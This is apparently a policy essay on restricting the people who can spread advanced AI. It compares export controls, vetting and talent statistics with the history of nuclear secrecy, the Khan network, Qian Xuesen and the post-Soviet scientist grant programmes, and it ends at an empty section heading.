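# Controlling the people who can spread advanced AI

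## What spreads, who carries it, and what governments can restrict

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to states, firms or individuals that did not have it. The term is most familiar from nuclear weapons but now also applies to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses. An AI capability spreads when somebody copies a model's files or acquires the specialised chips that train and run it, or when a person who knows how to build such models teaches others or goes to work for them. Governments have long used secrecy laws, licences, background checks and travel limits to control people who hold dangerous knowledge. These measures restrict what a person may learn, publish, teach or do for a living, and the countries that use them lose some research and talent.

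### What one engineer can pass on

An engineer who trains large models at an AI laboratory in San Francisco could give a competitor or a foreign government four valuable things: model weights, source code, training methods, and her judgement about how to make a large training run work.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with the file that stores them and enough computing power can run the model. Training sets hundreds of billions to trillions of these numbers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*), which is too many for anyone to memorise. An engineer who wanted to take them would have to copy the file, and her employer can try to stop her with access limits, logs and caps on outgoing data. A thief would have a finished product, but nobody could learn from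 the file alone how to build its successor.

Source code is also easy to copy. Because programmers write and read it, they can remember part of it and rebuild the main structure at a new employer without taking any files.

Training methods cover which data to use, in what order, and which changes to the algorithm make training cheaper. Some can be described in a sentence, so anyone who has heard them can pass them on, and the recipient can often test them at little expense. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in two models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

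The engineer's judgement is tacit knowledge, meaning skill acquired by practice or by working beside experts, which documents do not fully convey. Suppose her team tests twenty changes on a small model and six of them help. The team must then decide which of the six to include in a very expensive run. Practitioners report, as Scher notes, that many ideas which do well in small experiments do badly at large scale, and some of the most important innovations give a different benefit at each size. Someone who has worked on many large runs has a sense of which small results to trust. She could write down some rules of thumb, but a newcomer would still need to work next to her for a while. A team without such a person can run the larger tests instead, but these use more chips, so she is probably most valuable to an employer that is short of chips.

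*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes US chip controls as of February 2026. Washington had replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a processor just below the most advanced class. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill to extend export controls to computing power that foreign customers rent remotely.

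### How many people, and where they work

Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. He says the institute's rough estimates of how many people such a halt would have to reach range from thousands, counting only the technical staff of frontier AI companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company. He considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure.

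The choice of boundary affects which controls are practical. A government could interview several thousand people one by one, but it could not license the work of ten million without regulating most of the software industry. The estimate also assumes that humans still do the research. Scher expects AI systems, which can be copied, to take over a substantial share of it, perhaps all.

The best evidence on where leading AI researchers come from is a count of authors at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the field's most selective meetings. The count began with the 2019 conference, and MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) extended it to 2022. After MacroPolo closed, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the count in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026). They traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677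 authors at the 2025 conference and treated the country of a person's first degree as the country of origin.

| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| With a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, working in China | 57% | 69% |
| Of those with an American first degree, working in the United States | about 90% | 89% |

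The 2022 baseline is a little uncertain. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, put the American and Chinese shares that year at 42 and 28 per cent. The change since then is much larger than the discrepancy between estimates, so the reversal looks real. Ma and Yang say the likely causes are tighter American visa rules and a booming Chinese AI industry that offers graduates good jobs at home.

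The American workforce also includes a far larger share of people educated abroad than the Chinese one. Of roughly 3,500 sampled researchers working in the United States, 34 per cent took their first degree there, while 97 per cent of roughly 4,100 in China took theirs in China, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. A rule that sorts people by nationality would therefore disrupt American laboratories far more than Chinese ones. Similarly, in The Economist's own sample of 600 papers from the same conference, about 35 per cent of authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree, as many as had an American one, according to La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*.

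These figures cover people who publish and whose public profiles are complete enough to trace. Staff who train frontier models are a different and smaller group, and the companies do not release their nationalities. The closest substitute for a count is The Economist's review of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, which found that 15 per cent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The list included people in marketing and design, so it is a weak guide to the research staff.

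The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone, according to *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index. This is compatible with the net American gain of 2,145 researchers that Ma and Yang found, because their figure compares where people studied with where they work now and so includes moves made many years ago. Stanford's claim that the United States has more AI talent than any other country needs more caution, because the index's count of 220,520 American authors and inventors comes, as ThePrint reports, from a firm that tracks talent outside China.

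### Six means of control

An export control requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or persons, or for certain uses. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 governs exports of dual-use items. It puts the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security in charge of these controls, and the bureau keeps a list of controlled items and can also restrict unlisted ones based on who will use them or for what purpose (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*).

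Licensing disclosure to foreigners is the part of this system that most directly affects an AI laboratory's own staff. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which American law treats as an export to that person's country. Suppose that the engineer in San Francisco is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, and that her employer wants her to work with a piece of controlled source code. The procedure, much of which Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes, runs as follows:

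1. The laboratory establishes that the code is subject to control, either because it is on the list or because of its intended use.
2. It checks her status. A citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee needs no licence to see the code. She is none of these.
3. It works out whether sending the code to China would require a licence, since showing it to her in California counts as the same thing. Exceptions exist for some technology and for nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.
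4. It applies for a licence that covers her alone and encloses her résumé, from which officials assess the risk that she would divert the technology.
5. It keeps her away from the work until the answer comes. Approval may depend on safeguards such as a technology control plan, a firm's written procedures for who may reach controlled technology.

The work she would have done during the wait is lost, and the delay gives the laboratory a reason to prefer an applicant with a different passport next time.

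Most AI work has stayed outside this procedure. Cremean found that American controls on AI software cover only niche models whose weights are closed to the public. But what is controlled can change quickly. Just Security argues that a model's output can be controlled technology, for example when an employee tests whether an unreleased model will help with a chemical weapon. The Commerce Department can also act by letter to a single company, as it did in June 2026 when it required a licence for any foreigner to use two Anthropic models.

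Governments can also require licenses for what their own people do abroad. These rules control the person's work, even if no American product or document changes hands. The American rules apply to any US person, which means a citizen, permanent resident or protected person anywhere, a company organized under US law, or anyone in the United States. A Chinese engineer in California can therefore be a US person when she advises a chip factory in Shanghai, even though she is a foreign person when a colleague shows her controlled code. When such rules take effect, people who built careers abroad in good faith must suddenly choose between their jobs and complying with the law of a country where they may no longer live.

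Personnel vetting means checking a person's background, contacts and conduct before and during access to sensitive work. Legally, it is a condition of access that an employer can write into its own procedures or a government can impose through security clearances. Just Security favours a graded version in which most staff would be checked only for legal status and against government watch lists, while the few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face much closer scrutiny. Vetting takes time, intrudes on privacy and can damage relations with the people it singles out. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

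Governments can restrict publication through secrecy orders, licences to publish or compulsory review before publication. American export law exempts most open research under the fundamental research exclusion. Sanctions law can still apply to a conference, or its organisers can believe that it does. In March 2026 NeurIPS published a handbook that in effect barred papers from institutions under American sanctions, including Huawei and SenseTime. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the organisers withdrew the rule after four days, apologised, and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. By then Chinese professional bodies had called for a boycott and cancelled funding for scientists who wanted to attend. The conference lost some of its Chinese reviewers because of the mistaken rule. A deliberate rule would also prevent other scientists from reading and checking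 the barred work.

An exit restriction bans a person from leaving the country or requires her to get official permission first. Unlike the other measures, it keeps her in place whatever she knows or intends to say. China has adopted rules that allow exit bans of months or years on citizens who break export controls in ways that threaten national industrial or technological security, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). Exit restrictions take away a person's freedom of movement, and they may also harm the state if researchers who are already abroad decide that it is safer not to come home.

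Finally, a government or firm can use a contract or grant to pay people to stay, without forbidding anything. But it must keep up with the best rival offer for as long as the knowledge remains valuable. That has become harder for American employers. China recruits foreign researchers through programmes such as Qiming, and InfoCom reports that Ma told an interviewer pay in China's AI industry has come fairly close to Silicon Valley levels.

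### Who loses when access narrows, and who gains when it widens

When a government restricts access, the excluded researcher loses a project, a job or the right to travel, and her laboratory loses her work. The country loses part of its research output, and other scientists lose results they could have tested or built on. In return, the country may keep its technical lead for longer, and the people whom a hostile state or a criminal would have harmed with the capability are safer, though most of them will never know they were at risk.

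Wider access benefits researchers, employers and users who have no part in the rivalry between states. It also helps rival governments and malicious users get the capability sooner and for less money. Teaching one person can have all of these effects. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, returned to China and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models compete with American ones. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that many American start-ups now build their products on Kimi and other Chinese models because the models perform well for the price.

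Excluding someone makes sense only if the expected harm from her access is greater than the value of her work plus whatever that work would add to the strength of the rival who hires her instead. Officials will exclude too many people if they consider only the risk of a leak, and employers who think only about the work will exclude too few.

Nobody has measured all these quantities for AI, but there is some evidence on how often people leave. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019 and had published at that year's NeurIPS. In 2025, after six years of visa delays, prosecutions and a pandemic, 87 were still at American institutions, ten worked for Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. A ban on all 100 in 2019 would have deprived the United States of the 87 who stayed to keep ten from taking their American experience to China.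 The case for a ban is stronger than it would be if those ten were ordinary researchers. Two founded start-ups, Yang among them, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. Even so, a ban would not have erased what they already knew, and it might have driven many of the 87 to China too. The study also counts only changes of employer, so it leaves out what people pass on without moving, whether in open papers, in conversation or by theft.

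## Nuclear knowledge, from the 1946 secrecy law to the Khan network

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was the first American law to create a programme to restrict the spread of information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*. The Army had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, under strict secrecy. Congress kept the secrecy and gave control of the whole field to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

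### Information that is secret from its creation

The Act called the protected information Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing the uranium or plutonium they need, and on using those materials for power, except what the Commission chose to release. People call Restricted Data "born classified" because it is secret without anyone deciding to classify it, unlike a war plan, which an official must classify. Read literally, the law covers even a bomb design that a physicist works out at home from library books.

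That reading is hard to enforce against people who have never worked for the government. In 1979 the Energy Department sued to stop the American magazine *The Progressive* from printing a writer's conjectures about the hydrogen bomb. The attempt failed and drew attention to the article (MacKenzie, *Knowing Machines*, 1996). A student helping the American Civil Liberties Union also found a detailed weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

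The government had far more power over its own staff. The Act required the FBI to investigate a person's character, associations and loyalty before the Commission could hire them. A physicist who went to Los Alamos in 1957 recalled in Inference that every technical division required a Q clearance, the highest level, and that agents contacted many of his friends and neighbours before he got one.

Congress knew that secrecy hindered research. The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) listed support for private research among its purposes, alongside control of scientific information. Its 1954 successor, which Casemine reproduces, calls the free exchange of ideas and criticism essential to scientific progress, but the same section forbids any exchange of Restricted Data with other nations that the law does not specifically authorise.

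### Britain starts again

The ban on exchanging nuclear information with other countries hurt Britain most. Scientists there, including two refugees from fascism, had argued in 1940 that an atomic bomb was feasible, and more than twenty members of a British mission later worked at Los Alamos. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 to continue the collaboration after the war, but they kept the agreement secret, and few of the legislators who voted for the Act knew of it.

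Britain began its own project in 1947 and decided to copy the Nagasaki bomb. Its scientists had left their written records in America, so they compiled a manual from memory. MacKenzie reports that the most useful contributor was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist. Fuchs remembered the work exceptionally well because he had been describing it to Soviet intelligence. Unlike his colleagues, he had also taken papers with him.

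The team could list the bomb's components and explain its principle. They knew much less about how to make the parts, because the twenty-odd members had not worked on every job at a laboratory with a technical staff of about 3,000. The first plan for a British atomic research establishment, drawn up in 1944, provided for fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people outside its industrial workforce, over 1,000 of them on weapons. Britain tested its first bomb that October, after five years of work, compared with three for the Americans.

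Some of the delay had nothing to do with the Act. Other parts of the British state refused to release skilled staff, and the country had less money to spend on producing plutonium. But the Act also forced British scientists to repeat experiments whose results the Americans already had, which delayed an ally and raised its costs without preventing it from building the bomb.

The Act came too late to keep the bomb's design from the Soviet Union. In June 1945, Fuchs, who had access to the most secret work at Los Alamos, had given a Soviet courier a description and detailed diagram of the bomb. The Soviet Union exploded its copy in 1949, three years before Britain's test.

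The U.S. Congress began to relax the 1946 secrecy law with *Public Law 235* (1951), which allowed the Commission to share some Restricted Data with other nations under conditions that included a determination by the President. Full cooperation with Britain on weapons resumed only in 1958.

### Permission to help a foreign programme

Restricted Data rules do little to restrict an American engineer who knows nothing secret. Much of the skill needed to run a reactor or a fuel plant is unclassified industrial know-how, and a foreign government can hire someone who has it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *10 C.F.R. Part 810* (1986) addresses such cases and applies to everyone under American jurisdiction. It implements a section of the Atomic Energy Act under which Americans need the Secretary of Energy's authorisation to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing plutonium or enriched uranium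 abroad. National Law Review notes that the rule covers non-public technology for most of the nuclear fuel cycle and, like the deemed-export rule, applies even when the foreign recipient is inside the United States.

The Secretary can give permission in two ways. A general authorisation is a standing permission for a whole class of activities, and under the definition reproduced by CustomsMobile, nobody has to request it. The engineer can start work, though she may have to report it to the department. For a specific authorisation, she must apply, describe the work and its recipient, and wait until the Secretary finds that the work would not harm American interests.

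Whether an American needs general or specific authorisation to assist foreign nuclear activities depends on the country and the technology. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015), the first comprehensive revision of the rules since 1986, identified the destinations where general authorisation would cover most assistance. Under those rules, an American could train power reactor operators in France without applying, but needed specific authorisation to give the same training in China. She also had to apply for specific authorisation to help a French customer with enrichment, which can also produce material for bombs.

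The rules exempt public information and the results of fundamental research, so most university physicists can work and publish without thinking about Part 810. The burden falls on reactor vendors and their engineers. A foreign customer who does not want to wait for U.S. approval can hire a Russian firm instead. The American firm then loses the contract, and the customer still learns to run the plant.

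### Three physicists and a library

In the early 1960s American officials did not know how much secrecy about weapon design still helped to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and analysts had begun to speak of the "Nth country problem", the possibility that an unknown number of others might follow. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

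The Livermore laboratory in California, the second American weapons laboratory, ran the Nth Country Experiment to learn whether a small country could design a bomb without access to secrets. It began in the spring of 1964 with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden, another recent graduate, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has released much of what is public about the experiment.

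They could read only open literature, though they had unclassified help with computing and other technical work. The laboratory told them to avoid any contact with classified information. A committee of experienced staff followed their progress but communicated with them only in writing, because a raised eyebrow in conversation might have revealed that they were on the right track. All three held Q clearances, since under the Atomic Energy Act anything useful they invented would be secret from the start.

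The laboratory had expected the experiment to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. According to the documents, their design was detailed enough for a machine shop to work from. In April 1967 it went through what the laboratory called a "hypothetical test". Nobody built the device, but James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who managed the experiment, later told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima.

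The experiment is good evidence that by the mid-1960s a competent physicist could work out a credible bomb design using a library. Unlike the scientists at wartime Los Alamos, the three knew from the outset that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of later publications on explosives and reactors. The experiment is weaker evidence about what an ordinary small country could do. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of American doctoral physicists. They also used Livermore's computers and assumed that their imaginary country had the factories it needed. The report put the cost of a plutonium facility alone at about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and the wages of several hundred people.

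Because nobody had to build the device, the experiment left out most of the work that had occupied the British for five years. Frank himself argued at the briefings that blueprints convey only basic facts and that real understanding is much harder to pass on. Most of the report is still secret, including the list of open publications that the physicists read.

### What Khan took, and what he sold

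For a country that has a bomb design, the main obstacle is getting the nuclear material. A gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder, can supply it by separating the uranium isotope that bombs need from the far more common one. Captured German and Austrian engineers helped to develop the standard type in the Soviet Union after the Second World War. One of them, Gernot Zippe, returned to the West in 1956 and recreated the machine from memory, according to an encyclopaedic entry hosted by EPFL, a Swiss technical university. By 1960 Washington regarded the centrifuge as a serious proliferation risk. In documents published by the National Security Archive, the State Department adviser Charles Sullivan warned that a number of countries could use the process openly or covertly if developers worked without secrecy. The United States adopted a policy of denying the technology to others.

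Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe, got round that policy as an employee. In 1972 he joined an engineering firm in Amsterdam that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German enrichment company whose centrifuges descended from Zippe's. He visited Urenco's plant at Almelo without the proper clearance, and in 1974 he was asked to translate German documents on its newer centrifuges. After India tested a nuclear device that May, Khan offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister. He went home at the end of 1975 with copies of the designs, knowing which European companies made the parts. Many of those companies then sold to Pakistan legally, because export lists covered few individual components. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had never properly received the summons.

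Unlike a spy who photographs a file, Khan had worked beside the people who built the machines. Pakistan still needed years to get its centrifuges working well. According to American officials cited by MacKenzie, China also gave Pakistan a complete bomb design, which the Pakistanis reportedly took several years to master. One official remarked that having instructions does not guarantee success on the first try.

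From the late 1980s Khan and a group of middlemen sold centrifuge technology to Iran and later to North Korea and Libya. Libya, which had few engineers of its own, tried to buy a complete programme. Deliveries began in 1997 with about 20 finished centrifuges and parts for some 200 more. Libya then ordered 10,000 of a more advanced type, and the network supplied bomb drawings. In October 2003 American and allied authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme two months later. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and received a pardon.

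After six years of deliveries, Libya had completed one small set of nine centrifuges and said it had never put uranium through them. Much of the other equipment was still in boxes. Some essential parts for the advanced machines had never arrived, so the interception explains part of the failure. But Libyan officials also told international inspectors that they had nobody competent to assess the bomb drawings. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former State Department adviser, told MIT News' *3 Questions* that Libya's own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions seem to have held it back. Khan could sell Libya machines, documents and training, but the country lacked an organisation that could diagnose and fix machines that did not work.

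### Can a country forget how to make a bomb?

If weapons depend on skills that people learn from one another, governments can slow the weapons' spread by keeping skilled people at home. The Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) make the best-known case for this view in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argue that such tacit knowledge is crucial to nuclear weapons and dies out if nobody practises it. If all countries stopped designing and producing the weapons for perhaps two generations, they argue, a later government would still have the diagrams but would have to reinvent much of the craft.

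The leaders of the Manhattan Project badly underestimated how much work a bomb would take beyond the physics. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory called for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff had grown to about 3,000, and most of the unexpected work was in engineering.

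MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. The interviewees said a new designer takes five years to become useful and up to ten to be fully trained. One estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s and had never had more than eighty. Another had tried to write a classified textbook on weapon design but gave up.

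Their remaining evidence comes from the countries that built bombs after the United States:

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years | Close contact with members of an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No |

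Every later country took longer to build a bomb than the United States had, although each knew that it was possible. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's diagram but still repeated most of the American calculations and experiments. Knowledge was also hard to transfer within the United States. When Livermore opened in 1952, its cleared staff could read the Los Alamos records, but the staffs of the two laboratories were on bad terms and seldom worked together in person. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed, and it had no success until 1955. It had also deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos, so the lack of contact does not fully explain its failures.

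The table is weaker evidence than it looks. Its figures include the years each country spent producing plutonium or uranium, which may have been most of the total, and the countries differed in wealth and urgency. Britain, the only country in the table with close contact, was no faster than France. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that production times and resources rule out any precise estimate. They also concede that some designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress their own judgement, and that most of the designers had worked on sophisticated weapons. A crude bomb might need less judgement.

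The idea of uninvention has been partly tested since then. The United States exploded its last test device in 1992. Linton Brooks, then head of the agency in charge of the weapons, told Slate in *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* that one bus could carry everyone still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment. Yet the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* describes how the laboratories used supercomputers and smaller experiments to recruit and train a new generation. Other weapons work continued after explosive testing stopped, so the stronger claim that halting all of it would lead to uninvention remains untested. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, still lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the factors that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

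### Kemp's count of centrifuge programmes

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, is much less hopeful about controls. He concludes that nearly any state can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help and without materials that export controls could withhold. He examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and once-secret American and British studies of how hard the task would be. He and his colleagues also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen national programmes, including those of Pakistan and Iran.

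Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he counted 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. The commentator Peter Jenkins gives 13 of 20 that did so without outside help. Either figure is a clear majority. According to a passage from the article quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and might have cost as little as 20 million dollars in 2014.

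Kemp argues that the centrifuge has stayed the same while ordinary industry has become able to build it. The necessary tools were at the edge of what engineers could do in the 1950s, when Washington designed its controls, but they were commonplace by the 1980s. If he is right, Khan's theft saved Pakistan time, but Pakistan could probably have succeeded without it.

The study's successful programmes include those of Italy and Sweden, which had strong engineering industries, so Kemp's claim that many or most developing countries could now do the same goes further than the historical cases support. The study may also miss some failures, because a failed secret programme is less likely to leave records than one that worked. Libya's failed programme is in the literature because the country gave up its equipment to inspectors.

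Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies arises because they are about different tasks. MacKenzie and Spinardi study the design and manufacture of the weapon, while Kemp studies centrifuges, which are one way of getting material for it. A country could find centrifuges easy and still spend years on the bomb. Both studies also accept that later countries have to redo work for themselves, though MacKenzie and Spinardi emphasise how long this takes and Kemp emphasises that most countries manage it.

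MacKenzie and Spinardi disagree with Kemp about whether the work gets easier. They see no reason in principle why recreating a tacit skill should be easier than creating it the first time, though they allow that the civilian nuclear industry can supply some of the skill and that it helps to know a task is feasible. Kemp thinks general industrial progress has made the specialised skill much less scarce. His evidence is better for centrifuges, because he can point to countries that built them with small teams. Nobody has a comparable count for simple bombs, and the Nth Country Experiment can't substitute for one because its participants designed a bomb without having to make anything.

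Iraq shows why the disagreement matters for controls on people. It began a weapons programme in the mid-1970s, spent heavily, searched the open literature thoroughly and bought much of its equipment from Western companies, but it had no bomb by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi emphasise its shortage of skilled personnel, but also note that an Israeli air raid in 1981 forced it onto a harder route. Kemp thinks Iraq's own institutions, like Libya's, may have hindered it. Stopping foreign experts from going to Iraq could have held the programme back if it lacked skilled people, but would have made less difference if the problem was how the Iraqi state ran research, because the experts would have achieved less there.

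Kemp would rather address the reasons states want nuclear weapons, such as fear of their neighbours or a wish for status. He points out that most countries able to build a bomb have chosen not to. He does not dismiss controls altogether, and told MIT News that technical barriers can add to the difficulties of a state that already manages research badly. Controls on experts are therefore useful in a narrow set of cases. They can delay countries like Libya, but a country with capable engineers and a working research system will probably train its own experts.

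## Qian Xuesen's expulsion and the payments to Soviet weapons scientists

In 1950 the United States shut Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket engineer in California, out of military research because officials suspected he was a communist. Five years later he went to China and led its missile programme. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, tens of thousands of weapons experts had a reason to look for work abroad. This time the United States and its allies paid them to stay in their own countries and do civilian research.

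### Five years in Los Angeles

Qian, whose name is spelled Tsien Hsue-shen in American records, came to the United States as a student in 1935. He earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), joined a group of students building rockets there, and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 the Army sent him to Germany with the rank of colonel to question German rocket scientists. By 1949 he was a permanent resident and ran Caltech's new jet propulsion centre. Most accounts say he also applied for citizenship that year, though his wife later denied it.

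Qian had attended meetings of a Communist Party group in Pasadena, but the government never proved that he was a communist. The Army revoked his security clearance on 6 June 1950, and two weeks later he announced that he would resign. He told a senior Navy official that he wanted to visit China to settle family matters and then come back. Customs officers searched his packed belongings after the movers reported papers marked "Secret", and he spent two weeks in detention. A later examination found nothing classified in the luggage.

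The immigration service then ruled that Qian should leave the country, but forbade him to leave Los Angeles County without permission. Officials hoped that his technical knowledge would go out of date while he waited. He turned to the theory of control systems, which he could study without a security clearance.

The service lifted its order on 3 August 1955, when American and Chinese diplomats were negotiating over each other's detained citizens, and Qian sailed on 17 September. Chinese pressure probably helped to free him, but the sources cited here do not record a formal exchange, although many accounts say that Washington swapped him for captured American airmen. In the State Department's *Telegram 678 to Geneva*, officials noted that Qian was the only person the Chinese ambassador had asked about by name. They also told their own negotiator that any Chinese citizen could go home if he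 wished, whatever the two sides agreed. The agreement the two countries reached that September covered 41 American civilians, according to Time's *Prisoner Release*. A Wilson Center history of the earlier talks describes Chinese efforts to avoid trading convicted Americans for students.

### How much of China's missile programme was his

Qian became the first director of the Fifth Academy, the defence ministry's missile organisation, and led the development of the Dongfeng ballistic missiles. China fired one with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and launched its first satellite in 1970. He also helped build the universities and institutes that trained the next generation of Chinese engineers.

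Qian's leading role in China's missile programme is well documented, but China might still have built missiles without him, so it is too strong to say, as people often do, that the United States created the programme by expelling him. The Soviet Union supplied missiles, drawings and advisers in the late 1950s, and the first ballistic missile China built was a copy of a Soviet one. Other Chinese scientists had also returned from abroad. In 1964 China tested an atomic bomb, which was not Qian's field, so the state could evidently organise a large weapons programme under other people. Qian probably saved China several years, though nobody can say how many.

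Qian might not have stayed in America even if the Army had left him alone, but he had a senior post and permanent residence, and he began packing only after he lost his clearance. His five-year wait to leave kept him away from secret American work, so whatever he knew of it was old by 1955. The wait reduced his value as a teacher and organiser much less, and China needed those skills more than the details of American rockets from 1950.

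### How a grant worked

By the mid-1990s a mid-level researcher at a Russian institute earned about $100 a month, according to an estimate often repeated to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. Western governments feared that people who had built nuclear, chemical or biological weapons would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. Officials quoted in *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, guessed that the Soviet Union had left between 30,000 and 75,000 senior weapons scientists.

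In February 1992, US Secretary of State James Baker and Russian President Boris Yeltsin announced an International Science and Technology Center in Moscow (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). The European Union and Japan joined them. Schweitzer (2012), the centre's first director, recalls that the Russian parliament was not ready to ratify the agreement, so the centre opened under a provisional arrangement that lasted 18 years. It began funding research in 1994, and a sister centre in Kyiv followed a year later.

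A chemist who wanted a grant wrote a proposal with colleagues and sent it through their institute to their own government. The government had to approve it and certify that the senior members had weapons experience. The centre then forwarded the proposal to the donors. In Washington, officials and outside scientists checked whether the research was worth doing, whether at least half of the scientists were senior weapons experts, and whether the work could help anyone's arms programme. They rejected a proposal for a rocket to launch several satellites at once because it could also have launched several warheads. Before one meeting in 2001, the State Department found 92 acceptable proposals for the Moscow centre but, short of money, funded only 31.

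If the chemist's team won funding, the centre paid each member's wages directly into a personal bank account, which kept the money away from the institute's managers. A senior scientist received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian worker earned about $4. The donors also bought equipment and paid for trips to conferences abroad. Centre staff visited at least once during the project to interview people in private, check their timesheets against the financial reports and look at the results. They had to give the institute 20 to 35 days' notice before a visit.

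Most recipients worked on the grants part time. Of the 6,544 senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000, almost half worked 50 days or fewer. Fifty days' pay came to roughly $1,050, about as much as the average Russian earned in 260 days. The agreements did not forbid scientists to spend the rest of the year on weapons research for their institutes, and auditors had no right to ask what they did in that time.

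The US Energy Department ran two programmes separately from the centres. Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP) paired institutes with American companies, hoping to create permanent private jobs. The Nuclear Cities Initiative tried to bring other employers to the closed towns where Russia built its nuclear weapons.

| Programme | Main donors | Scale | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow science centre | US, EU, Japan | Over $860 million for about 2,760 projects, 1994–2012 | Left Russia in 2015 |
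| Kyiv science centre | US, EU, Canada | About $45 million for projects by March 2001 | Outlived the Moscow office |
| Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention | US | About $110 million by December 2000 | Still running at GAO's 2007 audit |
| Nuclear Cities Initiative | US | About $16 million by December 2000 | 2006 |

The Moscow totals come from the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013), which counts about 74,000 participants. Many of them were technicians or civilian researchers. Schweitzer puts the number of former weapons scientists at more than 30,000.

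The centres could reach only the people the host government allowed them to. Four biological institutes under the Russian defence ministry never submitted a proposal, which GAO considered a potential concern because Russia's intentions for its inherited germ weapons were unclear.

### Who received the money

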